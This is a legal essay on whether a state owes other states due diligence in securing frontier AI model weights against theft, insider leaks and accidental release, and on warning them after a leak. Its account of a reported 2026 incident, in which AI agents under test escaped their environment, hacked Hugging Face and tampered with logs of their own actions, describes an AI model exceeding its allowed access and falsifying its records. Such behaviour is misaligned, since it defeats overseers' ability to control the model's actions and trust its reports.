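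C can also add to state practice. Putin's remarks in 2017 contributed very little to custom because he blamed the United States without saying what duty it had broken. If C sends A a formal protest soon after the hospitals shut down, names the duty and reserves its right to compensation, a later tribunal can treat the protest and other governments' replies as evidence of what states think the law is.

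## Establishing what the state knew and how much care it owed

If a court accepts that A owed C some duty over the weights, C would then have to show that A's officials knew or should have known of the danger and did less about it than the duty required. A state with a leading developer would find it difficult to plead ignorance, because so much about the danger is now public. It is harder to say how much security the state should have insisted on, since no treaty or court has set a level.

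### Warnings, and what a state should have learned

A government that receives a specific warning and reacts too late is in the weakest position. In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool built the cruiser *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American diplomats warned the British government and sent it evidence, but the order to detain the ship came too late to stop it sailing, and it went on to capture or sink more than 60 vessels. In 1872 the arbitrators in the *Alabama* claims held that Britain had not used due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other cruisers.

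The Alabama arbitration is in some ways closer to a leak than the cases about mines and fumes are. A private firm made something dangerous, it left the country, and other people used it to do harm elsewhere. But Britain had agreed in an 1871 treaty to be judged under a due diligence rule, so C could not use the award to prove that a duty existed. C could use it to show the effect of a warning. A government worried about A's developers could write to A now, naming the firm and the weakness, which would make it much harder for A to say later that it did not know.

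Most claimants would have no such warning to rely on. In *Bosnia Genocide*, the International Court of Justice held that a state must act as soon as it learns, or "should normally have learned," of a serious risk of genocide. The Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, even though nobody had proved that the leaders in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men there. It did so because those leaders knew how intense the hatred in the area was and had information that should have alarmed them. The Court would have required actual knowledge to find Serbia complicit.

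C would argue from this that A did not need to know who was planning a theft, or when. It would be enough that A should have seen a serious risk of someone stealing the weights and doing grave harm with them. However, the Court said it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not laying down a rule for every duty of prevention. Under *Corfu Channel*, C also could not infer knowledge from A's control of its territory alone, so C would need to identify something that should have alerted A's officials.

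C would have to prove that officials had reason to think both that the model could do serious damage if misused and that people who would misuse it could get hold of it. Evidence that strongly supports one of these points may be useless for proving the other.

### Evidence from testers, spies and the firms themselves

Government testing mostly shows what officials knew about a model's abilities. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess the capabilities and security of early versions of their models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order encourages all developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators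 of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release.

C would argue that a government that wants infrastructure operators to see a model early probably does so because officials expect such models to help people attack infrastructure. Hospitals abroad often run the same software as hospitals at home. But an agency can learn what a model can do without learning where the firm keeps the weights or who can copy them. Unless the testers also inspected the servers, A could say that it knew the model was dangerous but had no reason to think it was badly guarded.

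C might never find out what the testers examined. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. International courts have been cautious about drawing conclusions from official secrecy. In *Corfu Channel*, the United Kingdom refused to produce some of its naval orders, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. In *Bosnia Genocide*, Serbia produced redacted minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and the Court declined to order unredacted copies. A could therefore probably withhold intelligence files without losing the case for that reason alone.

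Warnings about espionage help to show that someone could steal the weights. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story from December 2026, mentions two such warnings. In June the security firm CrowdStrike named China-affiliated hackers as the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, and in October the congressman Ro Khanna warned that Chinese theft of advanced models could endanger national security. China has historically denied such accusations. Neither warning seems to have concerned a particular server, but after both, a government could hardly claim that it had never thought of the possibility.

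Evidence of what the United States knew goes back at least to 2024. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) thank Anne Neuberger for her contribution to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND study that introduced the five security levels. She was then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, and a court would normally treat what a senior official learned in her job as known to the state. Faisal reports that Neuberger, now out of office, thinks the laboratories could do much more to protect themselves and that someone should require them to. A defendant state would answer that the government learned nothing about a particular firm from one official's help with a general study.

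Developers' own reports are the best public evidence of weak security. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's February report also had a section on the security of model weights, so a regulator could have followed the subject through the year without inspecting the company.

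This gives firms and their governments an incentive to be secretive, because a candid developer creates evidence against its own state. A court could reduce the problem by asking what A would have learned if it had asked the firm a few obvious questions. That would be a modest extension of "should have known". Only a small number of companies train frontier models, and their governments know who they are.

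Earlier incidents count as warnings too. After the Miqu and LLaMA leaks, no government could reasonably assume that a firm's customers and research partners would keep copies safe. The Hacktron test at OpenAI showed how far outsiders could get with the help of a commercially available model.

Both sides would probably cite the intrusions that the Reuters story mainly covers. According to the New York Times, US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to break into several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not verify the report. C would say the intrusions put the government on notice of what such attackers can do. A would say that if the CIA cannot keep them out, nobody can reasonably expect a private company to. A has a good argument against a duty to stop every attack, but it does not excuse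 leaving the weights on a server that an ordinary criminal could break into.

### How much care is due

Courts generally ask what a reasonable government would have done in the circumstances. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, identifies six factors that raise or lower the standard: what the state knew, its capacity to act, its control over the source of the danger, how likely harm was, how severe it would be, and how vulnerable the potential victims were. All of these except likelihood, which nobody can measure well, would raise the standard for a rich state that hosts a frontier developer.

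A state can also exercise control through companies other than the developer. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that states meet their duties over AI partly by regulating cloud and computing providers, which can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. The paper is mainly about people who misuse rented computers, but the same approach would make sense for weights that a developer stores with a cloud company, since A could regulate the company that runs the servers.

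In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. It called due diligence "a variable concept" and said that the standard must be stricter for riskier activities. It added that measures that are diligent enough at one time may become inadequate as scientific or technological knowledge improves. C would argue that A, having approved a security plan in 2024, had to keep reviewing it as models became much more capable and attackers acquired AI tools of their own.

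Nauru had prompted the request for that opinion because it wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared a liability it could not pay. The chamber declined to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, because companies would then choose sponsors with weak rules. The International Law Commission was a little more lenient in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. It accepted in its commentary that a state's economic level is relevant, but said that poverty cannot release a state from the duty altogether. The difference could matter if a developer put its weights in a data centre in a small country with cheap electricity and few inspectors. The chamber's reasoning seems better suited to that case, since a developer can move a file far more easily than a mining company can move its business.

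A might reply that it required the same care for foreigners as for its own people, and cite the Swiss shooting range in *Trail Smelter* as support. The *Alabama* award weighs strongly against this argument. Britain had argued that it did what its own laws allowed. The arbitrators held that a neutral government's diligence must be "in exact proportion to the risks" that the warring sides faced, and that gaps in British law were no excuse. If A also protected its own people badly, it would have failed them too, which would not excuse its failure to protect foreigners.

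The International Court of Justice's remark about irreversible damage, which it repeated in *Pulp Mills*, came from *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). That dispute arose after Hungary abandoned its part of a system of Danube dams that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia in 1977. The Court also said that states must take new environmental standards into account both when they start new activities and when they continue old ones. By analogy, a firm that trained a model in 2024 and still holds the weights in 2027 should protect them by 2027 standards.

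Hungary argued that the danger of irreversible ecological damage justified suspending the work, but the Court found that the danger was neither certain nor imminent enough. Hungary was trying to excuse its breach of a treaty, which is harder than showing that another state was careless. Even so, C would be unwise to rely on irreversibility without good evidence that the risk itself was serious.

Unlike most irreversible dangers, leaked weights can also become less dangerous over time. Once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, a thief gains little from stealing the old one. A court applying a variable standard should therefore allow A to relax the rules for ageing models but expect more care with new ones.

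The strictest language comes from the climate cases. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states owe "stringent" care in preventing marine pollution from greenhouse gases. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice used the same word for the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, because of how serious the threat is. It expected states to act on the best available science, pass and enforce rules for private companies, and assess risks in advance. What each state must do still depends partly on its means.

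C would like the "stringent" standard to apply here too, and part of the Court's reasoning supports that. A theft could cause grave harm in many countries, nobody can reverse it, and only the state of origin can regulate the firm. But the Court could rely on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Experts on the security of weights agree much less. Nevo and colleagues found that opinions vary significantly on what state hackers can do and how to stop them, and they described a lively debate over whether some models need protection at all.

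A court should therefore hesitate to hold that the standard is stringent for every AI model. The case for a stringent standard would be much stronger where A's own testers had found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or disable a hospital network. A would then have its own scientific evidence of a grave threat, and the lack of an international consensus would matter less.

### What RAND's five levels would add

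A word like "stringent" does not tell a judge whether the server was secure enough. RAND's scale is the most obvious source of detail. Nevo and colleagues identified about 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer, and noted that a weakness to just one of them is often enough to compromise its security. About a dozen are probably beyond criminals and other non-state groups but within reach of states. Each level adds protection against a more capable class of attacker:

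| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget, up to about | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Prompt software updates and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Weights kept only on company servers, encryption, regular security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Few central copies, few authorised staff, hardened interfaces, a programme to detect insider threats |
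| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | $10 million | Physical limits on how fast data can leave, special hardware that holds the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Completely isolated networks and help from national security agencies |

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than the answers a model gives. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the only connection out of the secure area carries one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy the whole file, even with nobody else using the connection, which gives the firm a reasonable chance of noticing. But serving more customers requires letting more data out, which weakens the protection.

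A disputed Financial Times report, the newest public evidence on leading developers, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, told the paper they are "not even fully" at that level. The gap between SL3 and SL4 would matter a great deal in the hospital example, because B's agents copied the weights first and the gang got them later.

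C can cite Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as something close to an admission by the industry. Anthropic says that keeping risk low across the industry would probably take security roughly in line with SL4 for AI systems that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. But Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 by itself. It argues that a careful firm would fall behind while competitors with the weakest protections set the pace, and that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers.

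C could quote this to argue that A had to act. If a leading firm says publicly that it cannot commit to adequate security alone because of competition, a reasonable government should at least consider requiring that security of every firm. A would reply that the policy contains one company's recommendations, and that the company has an interest in making its competitors bear the same costs.

A would have an even better reply in the RAND study itself, which says its levels "are not meant to be used as a standard". The right level depends on the model's abilities and on whether people can get similar abilities elsewhere. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that protecting a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers was not yet feasible, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. International law does not require the impossible, so a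 court should not find A careless in 2026 merely because its firms had not reached SL5.

A has a weaker feasibility defence when the complaint is about ordinary measures. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed several urgent priorities, including keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring skilled outsiders to attempt a break-in. They thought a firm could achieve most of the list within about a year if it made the effort. It would be difficult to defend a firm that had taken none of these measures by late 2026, or a government that had never asked about them. Anthropic's 2025 report on its own security standard covers access controls, monitoring and audits, which suggests that leading firms regard such measures as normal.

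The budgets in the table also date from 2024. Tools like Artex can automate attacks on many organisations in quick succession, so a given sum probably buys a more dangerous attack now. A firm that met SL3 two years ago and has not improved its security since may no longer meet it.

### What governments already require

C could also compare A with other governments that host AI developers, using their rules to show what informed governments consider reasonable. A court would not need to find that these rules are customary law for that purpose. The rules set procedures more often than levels of protection.

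The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks and for their physical infrastructure. Firms can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt measures to match. The code exempts a model from these commitments if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption is sensible, and A could use it to justify weaker protection for older models.

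California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance around the world. The United States could cite SB 53 in its defence, because international law treats the acts of a component state such as California as acts of the United States.

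But the law has an important gap for C. A developer must report a serious incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as a serious incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A firm that discovered a theft on Monday might therefore have no duty under that provision to tell officials before the gang attacked on Friday. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, broadly follows California's approach but shortens the normal reporting period to 72 hours.

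At the federal level, the United States has relied more on companies' promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

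The 2011 seabed opinion suggests that an accord of this kind would not be enough. The chamber held that a state could not meet its duty just by signing a contract with the mining company, and also needed laws, regulations and administrative measures. A would point out that the Convention on the Law of the Sea expressly requires those measures. But in any industry, a government that has only a firm's promise may be unable to act when the firm breaks it. The accord would help A more if officials checked whether the signatories were complying.

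Chinese rules are harder to compare because they mostly address other dangers. Measures in force since August 2023 require some providers of public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, largely because the government wants to control what the services produce. The network security rules are more relevant. They sort computer systems into five grades by the damage a compromise would cause, and require more protection for the higher grades. This is a graded duty of care, but it covers networks in general and does not appear to single out model weights. Several leading Chinese developers also publish model weights, and those weights do not need to be kept secret.

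If A had no rule at all, C could fairly say that A had done less than the EU or California. But the comparison would not establish that A should have required SL4, because neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a RAND level, and both leave the firm to write much of its own security plan. A would also say that too few governments have such rules, and the rules are too recent, to show what a reasonable government does, especially if the theft took place before 2026.

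C might have its strongest case against a state that had good rules and ignored them. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court expected states to enforce appropriate rules vigilantly as well as adopt them. If a firm had published a plan to keep its weights on three monitored systems, and A's regulator knew there were forty copies and did nothing, C would not need to persuade the court to adopt an outside standard. A government might conclude that it is safer to have no rules, but C could then argue that the government had never tried to prevent theft at all.

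### Guarding weights like plutonium

Nuclear security law is much stricter. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sorts material into three categories by type and quantity. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, for example, is in the top category. During storage as part of international transport, material in the lowest category must stay in an area with controlled access. The middle category also needs constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For the top category, only people whose trustworthiness the authorities have checked may enter, and the guards must be in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack.

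An amendment in force since 2016 extends the convention to nuclear material in domestic use and storage. It makes each state responsible for having a protection regime, with laws and a regulator, based on the state's current evaluation of the threat. Many governments turn this evaluation into a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant operator must be ready for. The government therefore chooses which attackers to prepare for, whereas the EU's AI code leaves that choice to the firm. The nuclear approach makes sense because the government has intelligence services, and the firm has an incentive to underestimate the threat because it pays for the guards.

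American nuclear rules also show how states and firms might divide the work. They do not require the owner of a power reactor to defend it against attack by a foreign government or another enemy of the United States, leaving that to the state. Foreign intelligence services are probably the most dangerous thieves of model weights, so it is strange to leave firms to defend against them alone. If A decided that no firm could reasonably be expected to stop them, C could ask what A itself had done to stop them.

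*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would move AI closer to this model. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months and set safeguards for each level, following the Department of Energy's classification of nuclear hazards. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. The proposal shows what a government could require, but not that the law already required it.

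A court should also be careful with the comparison, because states accepted the nuclear duties by treaty. Plutonium is easier to classify and count than model weights. Weighing plutonium can reveal that some is missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Open-weight models may also give a thief much of what a stolen model would, and plutonium has no comparable legal substitute. These differences make the nuclear categories a poor guide to how much protection a model needs. The idea that the government should identify the attacker is easier to apply to models.

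### Whether an upgrade is worth its cost

Suppose a security upgrade would cost the firm in A $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 3 per cent, and that a theft would cause harm abroad worth $5 billion on average. Lowering the chance by 7 percentage points would prevent an expected $350 million of harm a year, which is $150 million more than the upgrade costs. With the same reduction in risk, the expected benefit would exceed the cost as long as the average harm was above about $2.9 billion.

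International courts do not apply this formula, which Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 American negligence case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. C could still use it to explain why a precaution was reasonable, or A to explain why one was not. The sums hold only if A could have required the upgrade and the firm would have complied.

A would first dispute the numbers. No public record of hackers stealing frontier weights would let anyone calculate a yearly chance of 10 per cent, and an expert who put it at 4 per cent might be just as credible. If the upgrade then cut the chance from 4 to 3 per cent, it would avoid only $50 million of harm and would not seem worth its cost.

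Comparing only the totals can also hide measures that cost more than they save. Perhaps removing old copies and checking staff would cost $20 million and cut the chance from 10 to 5 per cent, avoiding $250 million. The remaining $180 million would reduce it only from 5 to 3 per cent, avoiding $100 million. On these figures, A should certainly have required the cheap measures, but the case for the expensive ones would depend on something other than average cost.

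The formula uses average harm, so it treats thefts that each do about $5 billion of damage the same as thefts that are usually harmless but have a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The law on prevention, however, gives particular weight to small risks of catastrophe. The formula also puts a price on deaths in C's hospitals, which a court considering the right to life might refuse to do. The $5 billion should include only the extra harm that the stolen model makes possible, not damage that the gang could have done with an open-weight model.

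The example does show why a firm may buy too little security when left to itself. If a theft would cost the firm $1 billion in lost business, spending $200 million on the upgrade saves it only $70 million a year. The larger benefit goes to people in other countries, who are neither its shareholders nor A's voters. The firm could therefore rationally refuse the upgrade, and A would have to make the firm pay for it.

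## Judging a theft, an insider leak and a negligent release

C's chances of success depend less on how the weights got out than on what A's government did beforehand and once it knew. Three hypothetical cases illustrate this. They all assume a court has accepted that A owed C a duty to supervise its developers, though C may well fail to establish that duty. They also leave aside whether the leak caused the shutdowns in C's hospitals.

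### Four ways for a government to fall short

A government may have no law on securing weights, a law that demands too little, or a good law that nobody enforces. It may also ignore a specific warning about a firm. C's lawyers should argue these faults separately, because each needs different evidence.

| Fault | What C must prove | Where C might find the evidence | A's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
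| No law | No binding rule covered the security of weights | Statute books | Officials supervised the firm in other ways |
| Inadequate law | A reasonable government would have required more | Expert witnesses, other countries' rules, A's own tests of the model | Nobody has agreed on the right level |
| No enforcement | Officials did not check, or tolerated breaches they found | Inspection records, the regulator's budget and staffing | Inspectors can miss one fault without being careless |
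| No response to a specific warning | Officials received the warning, could have acted and did too little | C's own letters, whistleblowers, criminal trials | The warning was vague or came too late |

The absence of a law is the easiest of these facts to prove, because A's statutes are public, but it is harder to prove that this absence is a breach. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention allow a state to meet its duty through "legislative, administrative or other action", so A could show that its officials had visited the firm and pressed it to fix problems, even though it had no statute on the subject.

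An ignored warning is the easiest fault to establish as a breach, provided that C can obtain a copy of the warning. C will already have one if it sent the warning itself. The court can then decide what a sensible official would have done after reading the warning, without setting a level of security for the whole industry.

Inadequate law is the hardest fault to prove, because C has to persuade the court that a government which did regulate should have regulated more strictly. C should cite the November 1986 fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel, which polluted the Rhine. According to the Commission's commentary, Switzerland acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in preventing the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry. No tribunal ruled on the matter, and the Commission relied largely on newspaper reports, but the example is still helpful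 because governments rarely admit that their rules for private companies were too weak.

### A theft that beat sound defences

Suppose A's law requires developers to protect model weights against criminal gangs and dishonest staff, which is roughly RAND's SL3. The regulator visits the firm twice a year, and in March it found two faults and made the firm fix them. A's testers judged the model about as good at hacking as a skilled professional. In September, B's intelligence service gets in through a flaw unknown even to the software's maker and spends six weeks copying the weights in small pieces.

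A had a law and enforced it, and nobody had warned it about this operation. C can therefore argue only that the law was inadequate, because A knew that foreign intelligence services wanted frontier models but designed its rules to stop gangs. If no firm could resist a foreign state on its own, A's security agencies should have helped, as governments help to defend nuclear plants. C could add that a strict limit on outgoing data would have made six weeks of copying slower and easier to notice.

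A would reply that it was obliged to make proper efforts, not to guarantee success. The UN General Assembly's *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) recognise that incidents "may occur despite compliance by the relevant State" with its duties of prevention. The General Assembly included that passage to explain why victims need compensation even when no state has broken the law. The passage supports A's position that it committed no breach, but the principles give C little help in obtaining compensation because they are not binding.

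On these facts, A should win because it had chosen a level of security that a reasonable government could defend in 2026 and had checked that the firm met it. C would do better to pursue B, but would still need to identify a duty that B owed to C.

Either of two changes to the facts could reverse the result. If A's testers had found that the model could disable a hospital network without expert help, A would have required protection only against gangs despite having its own evidence of a grave danger. The result could also change if A's intelligence service had spotted B's operation in its second week and kept watching, without telling the firm, to learn B's methods. Because the service is an organ of the state, A would have known about the theft while it could still have stopped it, and good laws and regular inspections would be little help to A.

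### An insider whom the regulator could have stopped

In the next case, A's law requires developers to limit access to weights to staff who need it, but an engineer who tests the model's translations can download the complete files, as can 400 colleagues. The firm's head of security raises this with her managers, who ignore her, and in February she writes to the regulator. The regulator thanks her and does nothing. In June, A's intelligence service tells a ministry that a foreign buyer is approaching the firm's engineers, but the ministry does not pass this on. In August, the engineer copies the weights and sells them.

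State A's law was adequate, so State C would complain that A did not enforce it and left two warnings unanswered. A would argue that neither warning named the engineer, that regulators receive many complaints from unhappy employees, and that screening private staff raises privacy and employment-law problems.

Britain made a more general version of this argument in the *Alabama* arbitration. Its counsel's submissions, printed in The Gazette, tied due diligence to a "reasonable ground of belief" and to "the nature of the thing to be prevented, and the means of prevention". C has the stronger case even under that test. The letter identified the firm, the weakness and the number of people with access, and the regulator could have addressed the weakness by ordering the firm to give fewer people access. It did not need to know which of the 400 would turn out to be a thief. The regulator also had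 six months to act, whereas Britain in 1862 had about five weeks between the American minister's June letter about the *Alabama* and the ship's departure.

A could still argue that the risk was clear only in hindsight. Sometimes that is fair, but in other cases there may have been warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No weights leaked in that incident, but it shows how warnings can come before a breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier.

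OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A competent person can misread a technical alert of this kind because it takes interpretation, whereas the letter in the insider case needed no interpretation.

C's main difficulty would be obtaining the letter. Its author could provide it, or it might become public when A prosecutes the engineer. A therefore has a reason to avoid a public trial, but failing to pursue the engineer would give C a separate complaint, since a state can be responsible for neglecting to bring an offender to justice. If C can prove that the regulator received the letter, it should win on breach. The intelligence report would strengthen the claim, but C does not need it.

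### Weights on an open server

For the negligent release, suppose A has no rules on weights. An engineer at the firm accidentally makes a storage folder public while moving files. Sixty people download the weights in the nine days before anyone notices.

C would argue that a reasonable government would at least have found out which firms held such files and how they stored them. The Commission's commentary supports this argument, since under it a state must take appropriate and continuing measures to identify dangerous activities. A would point out that few governments had specific rules, and that the firm already had strong commercial reasons to keep the weights secret.

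A's better argument is that no statute can stop someone from releasing the weights by mistake. But a rule could have required a second employee to approve any transfer of the weights, or software that blocked public access to the folder. Such precautions are cheap, and C would need to point to only one that the firm lacked. C therefore has a stronger case that A took too little care than it had after the sophisticated theft. Its case is weaker than in the insider leak, because the court would have to hold that A should have regulated a subject that few governments had.

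If A had required these precautions but never inspected the firm, C would have a stronger case, because C could cite *Pulp Mills* to argue that A had failed to enforce its own rules.

Suppose instead that the firm gave a complete copy to a university in state E, and the weights leaked from the university's server, which had an old password. E is then the state of origin, not A, because the university held the copy there. C could still complain that A failed to control the transfer. Under the 2001 articles, a state must require its prior approval for any major change in a dangerous activity. Sending a complete copy abroad is arguably such a change because it creates another place from which the weights can be stolen. If A knew about the transfer and did not tell E, E could reasonably say that it did not know there was a copy to protect.

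### Force majeure, lack of capacity and the firm's word

Article 23 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) excuses a breach caused by force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it "materially impossible" to perform the obligation. A state cannot use this defence if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had assumed the risk of it.

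Force majeure under Article 23 would probably rarely help A. If A supervised the firm properly, there was no breach to excuse. If it did not, B's hack, however skilled, was not what stopped A from passing a law or sending an inspector. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration (1990), France pleaded force majeure after flying a sick agent home from the Pacific island where it had promised New Zealand to keep him. The tribunal rejected the plea because the defence requires absolute impossibility, not just greater difficulty. A could use the defence if an earthquake had destroyed the regulator's offices the week before a crucial inspection. The defence would also matter more if a future treaty required A to guarantee that weights never leak.

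A probably did not assume the risk of theft by licensing the firm despite known weaknesses, though C might argue that it did. The International Law Commission's commentary requires the state to have accepted the risk unequivocally, towards the states to which it owes the obligation, and A makes no promise to C by issuing a domestic licence.

Lack of capacity can mean several things, and A should say which it is pleading:

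- If nobody knows how to stop a particular attack, A has a good defence.
- If A lacked money or trained inspectors, C could reply that a country unable to supervise a data centre full of frontier weights can refuse to host one.
- If A's regulator had no legal power to enter the firm's premises, the defence fails, as Britain's plea of inadequate laws did in *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*.

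A's officials may also say that they relied on the firm's assurances. This argument should succeed if they asked precise questions, checked some of the answers, and the firm deceived them anyway. It should fail in the insider case, because the firm's head of security had told the regulator that something was wrong.

Honest assurances can be mistaken too. If an official had called OpenAI on 28 June to ask whether its evaluations were under control, staff might well have said yes and believed it. Written records may also be unreliable. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents ran a large project to tamper with logs of their own actions. A regulator of frontier developers therefore needs some evidence that neither the firm's staff nor its models can alter.

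### How ten days went by in July 2026

A government that took every reasonable precaution can still breach a duty after the leak. Once A knows that the weights are gone, C can complain if A does not warn it. The Hugging Face hack helps show how such warnings get delayed, although it involved two companies and no stolen weights.

James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relays a report that OpenAI took that long to tell the platform whose models were responsible. The ten days are counted from the intrusion on the weekend of 11 July. According to Forlini's account of OpenAI's own report, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and took public responsibility on 21 July. By these dates, most of the ten days passed before OpenAI knew of its role.

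Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the attack and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It did not yet know who was behind the agents and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI then wrote to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realised that it was behind the attack only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

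For several days, one company had evidence of the cause and the other had evidence of the damage, but neither could connect them. The same could happen between A and C. If C announced that an unusually capable model was attacking its hospitals, a diligent government in A would ask the country's developers whether they recognised the attack or had lost any files. A would find it much harder to excuse not asking than not having guessed the connection by itself.

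Between states, the warning would also have to pass through more organisations. It might go from the firm to a regulator, then to A's foreign ministry, then to C's government and finally to the hospitals. If each of the four handovers took a day and the firm discovered the theft on Monday, the hospitals would receive the warning on Friday, the day the gang attacked.

### What firms need not report

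A's government cannot pass on what it does not know, and the firm's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why a firm may not have to report a theft under American state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable safety incident in the same way. The only category that does not require harm covers a model that deceives its developer, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone falls outside all three laws.

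Arnold and Llerena think developers should have to report the theft of a model even if it has not yet harmed anyone. They also criticise the required reports for containing little more than the date and a brief summary. They would allow a simple notice at first where a full report would hinder containment of the incident. On sharing between governments, they point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

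If A had no reporting rule, it could truthfully say that it knew nothing until the hospitals shut down, and C's complaint about a missing warning would fail. C would then have to argue that A should have had such a rule, which is harder. A court should not let A benefit too easily from arranging not to be told. The 2001 articles call for states to make emergency plans, and the Commission's commentary says that these should include early warning systems. Requiring a firm to send one short message when it loses its weights would be very easy, so a government with frontier developers would struggle to explain why it had not done so.

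### The warning that nuclear law requires

After Chernobyl, states set out what such a warning should contain in the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986). The treaty took effect only a month after its adoption and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

The Convention applies to accidents at private plants as well as government ones. A state must act even before radioactive material escapes, if an escape is likely and could matter to another state's safety. It must "forthwith notify", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the states that the accident may physically affect, and say what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever technical details are available, such as the suspected cause and the weather forecast,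 and add to them as the emergency develops. Each state must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

The emergency rule in the 2001 articles on prevention requires the state of origin to notify states likely to be affected "without delay" and by the fastest means it has, and to give them all relevant information available. In the commentary, "without delay" means immediately upon learning of the emergency.

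Neither text covers leaked weights, but C can still use them to show how a responsible government behaves when something dangerous has escaped. Under both, a state sends the information it has without waiting to understand the cause. After a leak, the first message could be very short, giving the approximate date a complete copy of the model left the firm, what the model can do, and the fact that the state does not know who has it.

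A need not work out which country is in danger before it warns anyone. It would object that it cannot tell whom to warn, because scientists can forecast where a radioactive cloud will drift but not where a leaked file will go. States also have no agency for AI that would receive the warning and pass it on, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear accidents. But the UN has run a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents since 2024, so A could send all of them a short notice and give fuller details to the governments it trusts.

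### Investigating, chasing copies and helping defenders

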